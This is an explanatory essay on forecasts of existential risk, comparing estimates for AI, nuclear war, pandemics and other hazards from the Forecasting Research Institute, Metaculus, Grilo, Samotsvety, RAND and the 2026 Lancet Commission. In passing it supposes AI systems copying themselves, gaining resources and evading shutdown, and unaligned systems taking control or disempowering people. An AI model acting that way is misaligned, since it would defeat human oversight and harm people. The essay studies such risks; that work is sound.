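Skill and risk estimates may still be related. Thirty-eight questions, several of them driven by the same events, measure skill poorly, which makes any real correlation look weaker. Suppose the true correlation between skill and worry about AI is 0.4, but luck accounts for three-quarters of the variation in scores. The expected correlation in the data is then 0.4 × √0.25, or 0.2. With a hundred participants, a standard test would miss a correlation of that size about half the time. The scores also mix topics, and someone who is good at forecasting the price of hydrogen may have no special insight into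 AI.

Even if the superforecasters misjudged AI progress, their 0.38% estimate for extinction isn't necessarily too low. That conclusion also requires the premise that they would have given a much higher figure if they had expected faster progress. (Similarly, people who were too hopeful about climate technology did not necessarily underestimate the risk from climate change.) The tournament gives the premise about AI only weak support, because the superforecasters' estimate rose to just 1% when they assumed human-level AI by 2070. The longer discussion of AI that Karger described in his interview tested the premise in more detail.

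### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg and colleagues ran this project in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024. They called it an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all taken part in the tournament and put extinction from AI below 1%. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, had recommended many of them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

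An existential catastrophe here meant either extinction or a collapse, lasting at least a million years, in which fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was smaller than $1 trillion a year. The definition leaves out a lasting dystopia with a large population, which Ord counts as an existential catastrophe. At least one worried participant lowered their estimate by moving some probability to an AI takeover that would not meet the definition.

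The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said this was because of how policymakers and the public had responded to the recent release of GPT-4, rather than anything the sceptics had said. Estimates also varied widely within each group. By the end, the sceptics ranged from 0.0001% to 2% and the worried participants from 2.4% to 55%. The highest sceptic and the lowest worried participant were therefore closer to each other than to most of their own groups.

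A survey after the project supported Karger's view that the two sides understood each other, since each could list most of the other's main arguments. The sceptics stressed that extinction requires many things to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for expecting it is mostly theoretical. The worried group thought instead that survival requires many things to go right. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary of the worried view left this point out. The omission is significant because the two sides disagreed about which outcome needs the long chain of events.

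### Which events would change their minds

The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, short-run questions whose answers would change their estimates of the long-run risk. For each question, they forecast how likely the event was to happen by 2030, and how likely they would consider a catastrophe by 2100 if it did. Their initial median estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 were 0.1% for the sceptics and 25% for the worried group.

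| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Worried: chance of event | Worried: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone writes five published reviews and five top-ten apps | 5% | 0.2% | 20% | 21% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
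| Three of five named safety researchers halve their own estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |

The sceptics' risk estimates depended little on progress in AI. If AI solved new mathematical problems, probably the event closest to the Olympiad result, their median would rise only from 0.10% to 0.12%. They also thought this event more likely than the worried group did, at 20% against 10%. They could therefore accept fast progress without expecting a catastrophe. To show that their risk estimate is too low, a critic has to argue that they are wrong about what capable systems will do or how well people will control them. The results on MATH and MMLU provide no direct evidence on either.

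A more modest version of the argument is that someone surprised by AI four times might reasonably trust the AI experts more. Giving the experts' 3% a weight of one-fifth and the superforecasters' 0.38% a weight of four-fifths gives 0.9%, more than double the superforecasters' own figure. But this assumes that people who are better at predicting AI's abilities are also better at predicting its dangers, and the accuracy study provides no support for that.

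The question of whether evaluators would find dangerous abilities did the most to narrow the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a typical pair, given the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%. If evaluators found the abilities, Blake's estimate would barely change and Yael's would rise to 30.5%, widening the gap. If they did not, Yael's would fall to 19.4%. The pair thought the second outcome more likely, so on average the gap would shrink by about one percentage point from 22.7.

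No single question could have been expected to do much more, because anyone who expected to be much more worried by 2030 should already have been more worried. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1%, for example, can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of raising that estimate to 1%, since a 10% chance of holding a 1% estimate already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

Some answers would widen the disagreement between the two groups. If well-known safety researchers became less worried, the worried group would too, while most sceptics would ignore the news. If the researchers did not change their minds, which both groups thought more likely, the worried group would become slightly more worried. The question each group would learn most from by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. A war between major powers would raise the worried group's estimate for AI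 to 40%, the highest figure for any event on the list. This fits Ord's view that war makes other risks worse.

Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret the stalemate. Rosenberg and colleagues had found that the worried group put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader suspected special pleading unless the group reasoned the same way about other subjects. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because past experience supports the sceptics. A third thought that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the group's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records was strong evidence against this one. The third reader's argument is weaker now, because the superforecasters' record on AI turned out to be poor.

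### What a longer horizon changed

The two groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years, 40% against 30%, because the question had changed in two ways. It covered a longer period and counted more outcomes, including the loss of half the population and a fall in average wellbeing below four on a ten-point scale. The survey's other answers make it possible to separate the effects of these two changes.

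| AI causes | Worried | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| Deaths of over 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| Any of the wider set of bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Any of the wider set within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

Widening the set of outcomes did most to narrow the gap between the groups when the gap is measured as a ratio. In percentage points, the gap grew from 20 to 27 with the wider outcomes and then fell to 10 over the longer period, so by that measure the longer period accounts for all of the convergence. The sceptics thought serious harm from AI this century was about 60 times as likely as an existential catastrophe. They also gave a higher probability than the other group, 4% against 2%, to people misusing AI in ways that greatly reduce wellbeing.

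The groups also expected the danger at different times. The sceptics gave a 12% chance of one of the bad outcomes in the century after 2100 and 20% in the eight centuries after that, while the worried group gave 3% and 1%. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045. The median sceptic said 2450, and three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen. Sceptics expected robots to lag behind software and some important tasks to still require people. They also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but people would not use it widely, compared with 4% in the worried group.

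### Other studies, and the questions still open

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for better warning signs. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimates of extinction from AI by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then rated each question by how much they expected to learn from its answer, as a share of what they would learn from knowing for certain whether AI causes extinction.

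Among questions ending in 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The most informative question overall, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffective, scored only 6.3%. The second, whether AI systems would take away people's rights or resources on a large scale by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, scored 3.6%. As in the adversarial collaboration, the superforecasters cared most about visible harm, while the experts also wanted to know whether researchers could make AI systems safe.

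The experts in this study gave a mean probability of 17% for extinction from AI, compared with a median of 3% among the tournament's AI experts. A mean usually exceeds a median on such questions, but the selection of participants probably mattered too. McCaslin and colleagues say that all their experts were highly concerned about AI and all their superforecasters relatively sceptical, so the study can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of prior opinion.

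Both follow-up studies concentrated on AI. Neither collected comparable estimates for nuclear war, pandemics and natural hazards from the same people, so they can't be used to update the tournament's ranking. The Forecasting Research Institute has also announced a panel of experts who will forecast AI progress repeatedly. This could show how their opinions about AI change over time, but it would help rank AI against the other risks only if the panel estimated those too.

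The tournament's next large batch of questions ends in 2030 and again covers several risks, including the use of nuclear weapons. Superforecasters and experts both expected about two international health emergencies by then, each with at least 10,000 deaths. One AI question is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so the result will favour the experts by nine to one if he does, but the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one if he doesn't.

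## Public forecasting platforms and forecasting teams

The Forecasting Research Institute questioned selected people over a few weeks or months. Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts and build up a score, has kept a set of questions about global catastrophe open since 2018. According to its *FAQ*, the headline figure for each question is the median of users' forecasts, with recent forecasts weighted more heavily.

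### From a tenth of humanity to nearly everyone

Tamay (2018), a Metaculus user, opened the "Ragnarök" series with *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, which counts a fall within any five-year period. Further questions cover what would cause such a fall, and whether a fall from a particular cause would reach 95%. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, by the creator of the series, defines near-extinction as a loss of at least 10% within five years and at least 95% within 25. A 95% loss would leave 400 million of eight billion people alive, 80,000 times the tournament's threshold for extinction.

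Multiplying the three answers gives the chance of near-extinction from one cause. Most of these values date from 2025:

| Question | AI | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Does the population fall by at least 10%? | 35% | 35% |
| If so, is this the cause? | 25% | 22% |
| If this is the cause, does the fall reach 95%? | 30% | 5% |
| All three multiplied | 2.6% | 0.39% |

The first two rows alone give 8.8% for AI and 7.7% for nuclear war. Metaculus users therefore consider the two almost equally likely to kill a tenth of humanity, and nearly all of AI's sevenfold lead comes from the third question. In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*, 468 forecasters answered the question on AI as the cause, but only about 300 answered the third question for AI, and 196 answered the nuclear version.

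The third answer for AI has also changed a lot. The inputs in Grilo's *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes* (2022) imply that it was 75% in October 2022. Metaculus at one point showed 45%, with answers spread between 13% and 86%. The answer was 22% by August 2025 and back at 30% by the end of October. The answer for nuclear war was 4% in 2022 and 5% later. If the other answers stay as they are in the table, AI is five times as likely as nuclear war to cause near-extinction when its third answer is 22%, and 17 times as likely when it is 75%.

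The results also depend on whether the median or the mean is used. For the third nuclear question, Metaculus showed a median of 5.0% and a mean of 11.2%, and using the mean would raise the nuclear result from 0.39% to 0.86%. On *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, Metaculus showed a median of 1% and a mean of 13.2% among 70 forecasters, so a minority must have given very high answers.

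Multiplying medians from separate questions can also understate what the users believe, because someone who is pessimistic about one question is often pessimistic about the next. Suppose one user answers 60%, 50% and 50% to three questions, and another answers 10% to all three. Multiplying each user's answers gives chances of near-extinction of 15% and 0.1%, which average 7.6%. Multiplying the average answers to the three questions (35%, 30% and 30%) gives only 3.2%.

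*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reports a Metaculus figure from March 2026 of 5% for extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about three percentage points, close to the 2.6% in the table. The 5% is mostly consistent with the October 2025 figure of 1% for *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, a Metaculus question that jzima (2017) wrote and about 1,800 people have answered. Metaculus users give a 22% chance that extinction would follow within 20 years if the population fell below 400 million, and 22% of 5% is 1.1%. Only 44 people had answered the question behind the 22% figure, so the close agreement may be partly luck.

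Metaculus also calculates a second figure that gives more weight to users with good records. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* reports that in September 2023 this weighted figure for near-extinction was 3.39% from AI, 0.07% from engineered pathogens and 0.06% from nuclear war. The AI figure had roughly doubled since June 2022, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, while the other two had not changed. On this measure, near-extinction was 56 times as likely from AI as from nuclear war, partly because the weighted forecasts implied that only about one in 50 nuclear catastrophes would lead to near-extinction, compared with more than half of AI catastrophes.

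### Points that nobody can collect

A forecaster who cares only about points has a reason to give a low estimate of extinction. Scoring rules such as the Brier score normally give forecasters the best expected score for reporting what they believe. But nobody would be alive to receive a score after extinction, so only the score for survival matters, and a forecast of zero makes that score as good as possible. One Metaculus user made this point as a half-joke in the comments on a long-term question, and a reader of *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* worried that other users took it seriously.

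Near-extinction would leave some users alive, so they have less incentive to understate its probability than that of extinction. A user who believes an event has probability *q*, and would survive it with probability *s*, minimises their expected Brier penalty by reporting *qs* / (1 − *q* + *qs*). For a 10% fall in population, *s* is about 90%, so a user who believes 35% should report 33%, a small distortion. For near-extinction, *s* is at most 5%, so a user who believes 30% should report at most about 2%. The users whose median forecast for AI was 30% were evidently not lowering their forecasts in this way, unless their real estimates were far higher.

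Another reader doubted that points could matter by 2100. This reader put the chance that Metaculus would still exist at 6%, the chance that a given user would be alive at 1%, and the chance that a surviving user would still care at 15%. Together these come to about one in 10,000, so even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh the points. The reader thought the temptation to answer low was more serious on questions that end sooner. The argument is good, but it also means that points give users no reason to think hard about the 2100 question, and careless answers are probably a bigger problem there than deliberately low ones.

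Metaculus question series on any subject have leaderboards but no prize money or medals. This removes a reward for dishonest answers without adding one for honest answers. Weighting users by their records favours skill, but those records come from settled questions and can't show how someone treats a question that nobody may be able to score. The website that Growiec and Prettner cite for their Metaculus figure warns that the forecasts are probably too optimistic for this reason. The tournament's organisers addressed the problem more directly by paying participants for predicting one another's answers.

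### Grilo's step from near-extinction to extinction

The Ragnarök questions stop at a 95% loss. Grilo tried to estimate how often such a disaster would end in extinction, either during this century or later. He took the probabilities of 10% and 95% losses from Metaculus and interpolated linearly to get probabilities for the losses in between. He then took the chance of extinction for each size of loss from guesses by Luisa Rodriguez, who had studied whether humanity could survive the collapse of civilisation.

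Rodriguez thought extinction fairly unlikely even after enormous losses. If a disaster killed 99.99% of people, wrecked infrastructure and disrupted the climate, she put the chance of extinction at 10% to 30%. Without the damage to infrastructure and climate, she thought the chance would pass 50% only when between 8,000 and 80,000 people were left. Grilo added his own guesses about how often each cause would bring such damage. For an AI catastrophe that killed at least 95% of people, his assumptions give a 39% chance of extinction, and 39% of 7.2% is 2.8%.

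| Cause | At least 10% lost | At least 95% lost | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 9.6% | 7.2% | 2.84% |
| Other risks | 7.4% | 1.7% | 0.70% |
| Nuclear war | 9.6% | 0.38% | 0.30% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.96% | 0.42% | 0.25% |
| Synthetic biology | 9.6% | 0.86% | 0.22% |
| Climate change and geoengineering | 1.6% | 0.016% | 0.011% |

AI, nuclear war and synthetic biology have the same value in the first column. As in the 2025 values, AI's lead comes from forecasters' belief that an AI catastrophe would leave few survivors.

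In Grilo's results, AI's share of the total risk is similar to its share in Ord's table, but nuclear war's share is about 12 times as large as in Ord's and synthetic biology's is a quarter as large. Grilo acknowledged that his figures are for extinction, while Ord's are for existential catastrophe. He also compared his results with the 2008 Oxford survey, adjusted to the same period. His estimates were lower for every cause, by 34% for AI and by 94% for nanotechnology.

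The nuclear figure is less reliable than it looks because Grilo's straight lines start from the assumption that every cause is certain to reduce the population by some amount. For nuclear war, this means a 90% chance of losing up to a tenth of humanity, with every loss in that range equally likely. These smaller disasters account for 18% of his nuclear extinction risk and none of the risk from synthetic biology. Without them, the nuclear risk would fall to 0.25%, barely above the risk from synthetic biology.

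Grilo pointed out that his inputs contradicted each other. Metaculus users gave a 4.16% chance of losing 95% of humanity from any cause, but a 7.2% chance of losing it from AI alone. Nobody could consistently hold both views, but different users had answered different questions. Grilo estimated a 1.77% chance of extinction from any cause when he used the general questions directly, which was lower than his estimate for AI. When he combined the separate causes as if they were independent, the total was 4.26%.

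### Samotsvety and the next ten years

Several members of Samotsvety, a forecasting team, had expressed concerns about relying on Metaculus in this way. In October 2024, Samotsvety published its own forecasts on a much nearer-term question. Seven forecasters estimated the chance that each danger on a list would directly kill more than a million people in any one year of the next ten.

| Cause | Estimate | Range |
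|---|---|---|
| War | 23% | 18% to 40% |
| Natural pandemic | 22% | 10% to 30% |
| The unexpected | 21% | 15% to 30% |
| Third world war | 12% | 5% to 40% |
| AI | 10% | 1% to 40% |
| Climate change | 2.5% | 1% to 5% |
| Accidents with biology or chemicals | 2.4% | 0.8% to 10% |
| Biological weapons | 2.2% | 2% to 2.5% |
| Volcanoes | 1% | 0.2% to 2% |
| Asteroid impact | 0.02% | No range |

The team combined the answers for most rows with the geometric mean of odds, but used the best available model for volcanoes and asteroids. Not everyone answered every question, and only three people gave a figure for biological weapons. The table gives 23% for war, while the text below it gives 25% and lists five answers. Adding a sixth answer of 18%, the bottom of the range in the table, would produce 23%, so the team probably received one forecast late.

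One event can count in several rows. If a country fighting a third world war used a biological weapon invented by an AI system, the deaths would count under AI, biological weapons and war. One forecaster gave a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, and put the chance of a million deaths at 70% if it arrived and 20% if it did not, which gives an overall estimate of 40% for AI. In a comment on war, apparently the same forecaster started from the same 40% chance of superintelligence and expected it to make war more likely, so the AI and war rows include some of the same risk.

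The listed answers for AI were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The geometric mean of their odds gives 9.7%, and their ordinary mean is 17.3%. AI would rank below war, natural pandemics and the unexpected even with the ordinary mean, so its lower rank is not due to how the team combined its answers.

For war and disease, the forecasters could work from past cases. They counted four pandemics in the last hundred years that met the threshold: COVID-19, HIV/AIDS and the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968. At that rate, the chance of at least one more in ten years is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 33.5%. Most forecasters gave a lower figure, citing better medicine among their reasons. For war, one forecaster used data from 1400 to 2000 and got 21.5%. There are no comparable cases for AI, and the highest AI estimate is 40 times the lowest, whereas the highest estimate for natural pandemics is three times the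 lowest.

As in the 2008 survey, war and natural disease rank above AI when the question is about a million deaths rather than extinction. The ranking of biological risks also reverses. Samotsvety considered a natural pandemic ten times as likely as biological weapons to kill a million people in a year, while Ord rated engineered pandemics a far greater threat to humanity's future than natural ones.

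AI ranks lower in the Samotsvety table, but the team still thought it dangerous in the short run. They gave AI a 10% chance of killing a million people within ten years. Respondents to the 2008 survey gave superintelligent AI the same chance over about 92 years, up to 2100, although Samotsvety's estimate also covered less capable systems. Nuño Sempere, who wrote up Samotsvety's results, was struck more by the figure for war, a danger he thought his own circles comparatively neglected.

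## The RAND assessment of 2024 and the Lancet Commission of 2026

Governments and medical journals took up the comparison later than philosophers and forecasters did. In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required the Department of Homeland Security to have experts assess the dangers that could devastate civilisation or end the human species. RAND, an American research organisation, wrote the assessment, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), which covers AI and five other hazards. In 2026 a commission of the medical journal The Lancet put AI on a list that also includes obesity and smoking.

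### Six hazards for the US government

The RAND assessment covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. The Act defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. It defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization" at the global scale (quoted in Pielke, 2024, *Global Existential Risks*).

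Congress used "existential" more narrowly than Ord did. Under the Act, a permanent AI dictatorship that kept everyone alive would count as a global catastrophe but not an existential one. The Act also defines global catastrophe more loosely than the tournament did, because it sets no minimum death toll. COVID-19 arguably qualifies under the Act, although it killed far less than the 10% of humanity that the tournament required.

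For each risk, RAND gives the likelihood and consequences only "where feasible", together with the causes, the uncertainties, and whether the risk is likely to change in the next decade. Likelihoods are easiest to estimate for asteroids and supervolcanoes, because craters and volcanic deposits show how often large events have happened. There is no such record for AI, and even Samotsvety's ten-year forecasts for it, published in the same month, differed by a factor of 40.

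Changes in the risk from AI are also harder to predict. Asteroids will hit the Earth at much the same rate in ten years, but the danger from AI depends on how fast the systems improve, how widely people use them and how well the safeguards work. Better safeguards could lower the risk while greater abilities raise it, so even someone who knew today's level could be unsure whether it will rise or fall.

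RAND recommended that the federal government pay for research to reduce the uncertainty about these risks, and that it develop plans where an assessment has adequate evidence behind it. Another recommendation was to adapt planning to uncertainties that nobody can resolve. That last piece of advice seems the most useful one for AI, since a government that waits for a reliable probability before it plans may wait indefinitely. (RAND researchers returned to the subject in 2025 with a separate study of how AI might cause extinction.)

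### How the Lancet Commission arrived at 17 threats

The Lancet announced its Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health in December 2022. The chairs were Natalia Kanem, then head of the United Nations Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, director of the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a University of Washington centre that compiles worldwide disease statistics. IHME (2022) listed pandemics, climate change, conflict, demographic change, obesity and drug-resistant infections among the subjects, and left room for others that might emerge. This first list did not include AI. Before publication, Murray discussed the work on a podcast from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME* calls malicious use of AI a "wildcard".

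The commission presented its findings in Berlin on 11 October 2026. According to The Tribune's *Limiting warming to 1.8°C could prevent loss of 1.89 billion years*, it had examined hundreds of possible threats and kept 17. A threat qualified if it would cause at least one billion disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) between 2025 and 2100, if policy could still change it, and if the commission had enough data to model it. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to death, illness or disability. COVID-19 caused about 500 million DALYs, so the threshold is equivalent to about two such pandemics.

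Kanem called the definition of a threat "deliberately inclusive", in remarks that Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, reports from the launch. The commission put two threats, malicious AI and nuclear conflict, in a class of their own because they have what it calls extinction potential. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, lists the other 15:

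- air pollution, climate change, natural pandemics and antimicrobial resistance
- obesity, smoking, high alcohol use, high blood pressure, poor mental health and unhealthy ageing
- childhood malnutrition, low educational attainment, income inequality, conventional armed conflict and the collapse of international health aid

The Lancet Commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes, both of which are in the RAND assessment, because it judged them too unlikely before 2100. It also left out mirror life, hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. Nobody has made such an organism, and the commission thought it too early to quantify the danger. There has been no global AI catastrophe either, but the commission included AI, probably because forecasters had already published probabilities for it.

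### What "amenable burden" measures

The commission's main figure for each threat is its amenable burden, the difference in health loss between the worst and best futures that the commission considers plausible. Suppose a country would lose 100 million DALYs to smoking by 2100 on current trends, 60 million if taxes and treatment work well, and 130 million if cigarette sales grow. The amenable burden is 130 million minus 60 million, or 70 million DALYs. The calculation does not use the 100 million expected on current trends.

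If an event may never happen, the calculation also needs its probability in each future. A war that would cause 1,000 million DALYs might, for example, have a 4% chance of happening in the worst future and a 1% chance in the best. The expected losses are then 40 million and 10 million DALYs, so the amenable burden is 30 million, far less than the war would cause if it happened.

Accounts of the report differ on which quantity has to reach one billion DALYs. Kanem spoke of the total loss forecast in the reference scenario, while Dockrill applies the threshold to the avoidable loss. A disease that would cause five billion DALYs whatever anyone did would meet the threshold on Kanem's account but not on Dockrill's. The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* describes the measure as cumulative expected amenable DALYs, which favours Dockrill's reading.

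Dockrill gives the figure for obesity, which includes poor diet and low physical activity. The Tribune gives the figures for AI, nuclear conflict and climate change. In Brazil, Correio do Estado's *Especialistas identificam 17 ameaças catastróficas à saúde humana* adds a figure for cuts to health aid, with 70% of the loss in sub-Saharan Africa.

| Threat | Amenable burden, 2025–2100 | Equivalent in COVID-19 pandemics |
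|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 23.1 billion DALYs | 46 |
| Malicious AI | 10.4 billion | 21 |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 billion (133 million deaths) | 19 |
| Climate change | 1.89 billion | 4 |
| Cuts to health aid | up to 1.5 billion | 3 |

The climate figure compares warming of about 1.8°C with warming of 4.4°C. Low educational attainment and income inequality have the next-largest burdens after obesity among the 15 threats without extinction potential. Natural pandemics are harder to rank. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* describes AI's 10.4 billion as about equal to the burdens of pandemics and obesity, but obesity's burden is more than twice AI's, so the comparison with pandemics may be just as imprecise.

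The burdens can't be added together because the commission calculated each one separately. If an obese smoker with high blood pressure dies of a heart attack at 50, the lost years can count under all three threats.

### How probability entered the AI figure

The Tribune reports that the figures for AI and nuclear conflict account for both impact and probability. The 133 million deaths are therefore an average over futures with and without a war, not a forecast of how many people a nuclear war would kill. If a war would kill two billion people, for example, good policy would have to cut its probability by 6.65 percentage points to avert 133 million expected deaths.

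For AI, the commission had no past disasters to model, so it turned to expert opinion and superforecasters. Anderson reports that it puts the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.4% according to superforecasters and 3% according to AI specialists. He traces these figures to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, where the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The commission almost certainly reused those results, although CNN refers to forecasters it "worked with", because a new survey would have been unlikely to produce the same two medians, especially after four years of rapid change in AI.

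The commission's AI figure therefore does not independently support the tournament's. It also rests on forecasts that the tournament's participants gave before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on which group the commission believed. Its nuclear figures work out at about 70 DALYs per death. That is more than most people alive today have left to live, so the total presumably includes illness and injury among survivors. At the same rate, the death of eight billion people would cost about 560 billion DALYs, and multiplying this by the tournament's probabilities of extinction gives an expected loss for each cause:

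| Probability of extinction by 2100 | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| AI, specialists: 3% | 17 billion DALYs |
| AI, superforecasters: 0.38% | 2.1 billion |
| Natural hazards, both groups: 0.004% | 0.02 billion |

AI would be about as large a threat as climate change if the superforecasters' figure is used, and much closer in size to obesity if the specialists' figure is used. The published 10.4 billion lies between these two results. It would correspond to a difference of about 1.8 percentage points in the chance of extinction between the worst and best futures, or less if smaller AI disasters account for some of the loss. The calculation also shows why asteroids and supervolcanoes fell so far below one billion, although smaller impacts and eruptions would add something to their total.

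The tournament's medians could not have supplied the whole AI figure. Participants estimated how likely extinction was, given whatever they expected governments and companies to do. Calculating an amenable burden requires two other probabilities, one if AI is managed well and one if it is managed badly. Someone had to choose these, or assume how much of the risk good policy would remove. If the commission took the superforecasters' odds for its best future and the specialists' for its worst, the result would measure how much the two groups disagree about AI and provide very little information about what policy could achieve.

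The nuclear figure also depends on judgement, but the commission had more evidence to work from. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* quotes the commission's count of 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. CNN contrasts the theoretical estimate for AI with the obesity estimate, which is based on data from every country.

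### What the new measure does to AI's rank

In the tournament, both superforecasters and specialists thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. In the Lancet figures, the expected loss of healthy life from AI is only 11% greater than from nuclear war, a difference far too small to matter when the two probabilities of extinction from AI differ by a factor of eight. The gap probably shrank because DALYs also count disasters that leave survivors. A nuclear war that kills two billion people is not counted in an extinction forecast, but it accounts for a large part of the expected loss of healthy life.

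Obesity ranks above AI for a related reason. It cannot end humanity, but it is almost certain to shorten or worsen a very large number of lives. DALYs also leave out people who would never be born, so if a disaster kills 99% of humanity, killing the remaining 1% adds only about a hundredth to the total. Parfit and Bostrom thought this last step was by far the greatest loss, and anyone who agrees with them will put AI well ahead of obesity even with the same probabilities. A health minister who cares mainly about people now alive or born this century has good reason to prefer the commission's measure.

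The commission's categories raise AI's figure. The commission calls the threat "malicious" AI, but the pathways quoted by Common Dreams include loss of control to unaligned systems seeking to disempower or eliminate people, as well as AI-designed bioweapons, autonomous nuclear weapons and ransomware attacks on hospitals and banks. This is broader than misuse, and arguably broader than Ord's "unaligned AI". The commission's only pandemic category is for natural pandemics, so engineered disease, which Ord ranked second among the named dangers, seems to be covered only if AI helped to make it. RAND has a single category for severe pandemics, where most readers would expect to find engineered ones.

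Nuclear war also overlaps with AI. The commission lists AI deployment of nuclear weapons among the ways a nuclear conflict could begin, and autonomous nuclear weapons among the dangers of AI. The two burdens may therefore include some of the same deaths. They differ by 11%, so counting those deaths only once could reverse which is larger.

None of this undermines the commission's purpose, which was to prompt action and not to rank the threats, according to a Lancet editorial quoted by CNN. But amenable burden would be an incomplete guide to spending even if the probabilities were exactly right, because it leaves out cost. Cutting obesity might avert twice as many DALYs as making AI safer and still be the worse investment if it cost ten times as much.

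### Responses, and a different choice by the Global Challenges Foundation

Early coverage concentrated on extinction. The Lancet's editorial had encouraged this by warning that either danger would "inflict an apocalypse on humanity", though it called both unlikely. In *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn* (2026), the science writer Julian Cribb described the report as the first international scientific study to project the likelihood of human extinction within the century. The Oxford survey had published such projections 18 years earlier, and the tournament from which the commission took its odds for AI had also published them.

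Anderson compared the odds with much higher figures from people in the industry. The month before, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, had put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. This is over three times the specialists' 3%, and for a much shorter period. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given 25%, but for things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes short of extinction. These are individual opinions from people who chose to speak publicly, so they can't replace the median of a group, but they suggest that a survey of AI specialists in 2026 might not give 3% again.

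The Global Challenges Foundation, by contrast, has narrowed its coverage of AI. Its 2015 list gave AI a range of up to 10%, far above any other danger, but its 2026 report lists AI only in military decision-making. There, AI matters because it could make a war more likely or harder to stop, so an estimator would naturally count the deaths under war. The report omits the danger of an AI system taking control without any army's help, which Pamlin and Armstrong described for the foundation in 2015.

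## How figures for nuclear war, pandemics, climate and natural hazards are built

Participants in the surveys and tournaments mostly reported a final number. For dangers other than AI, researchers can also start from a record of past events, such as craters, epidemics or nuclear false alarms. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) collects 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard and sorts the methods behind them into ten types. It rates each method for rigour, handling of uncertainty, usefulness and accessibility (how easily a small research group could apply it).

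| Method | Rigour | Accessibility | Main uses so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely analytical arguments, such as the doomsday argument | Very low | High | Overall risk |
| Extrapolation from past events and simple models | Low | High | Volcanoes, asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war |
| Fault trees, which map the ways a system can fail | Medium | Medium | Nuclear war, AI |
| Bayesian networks, which also allow for causes that affect each other | High to medium | Low | None |
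| Adapting large scientific models | High | Very low | Climate, pandemics, asteroids |
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | High | Overall risk, climate, asteroids, nuclear war |
| Surveys that average opinions | Medium | Medium | AI, nuclear war, overall risk |
| Averages that give better judges more weight | Low to medium | Low | None |
| Structured questioning and discussion among experts | High to medium | Low | Pandemics, nuclear war, overall risk |
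| Prediction markets | Medium | Medium | Overall risk |

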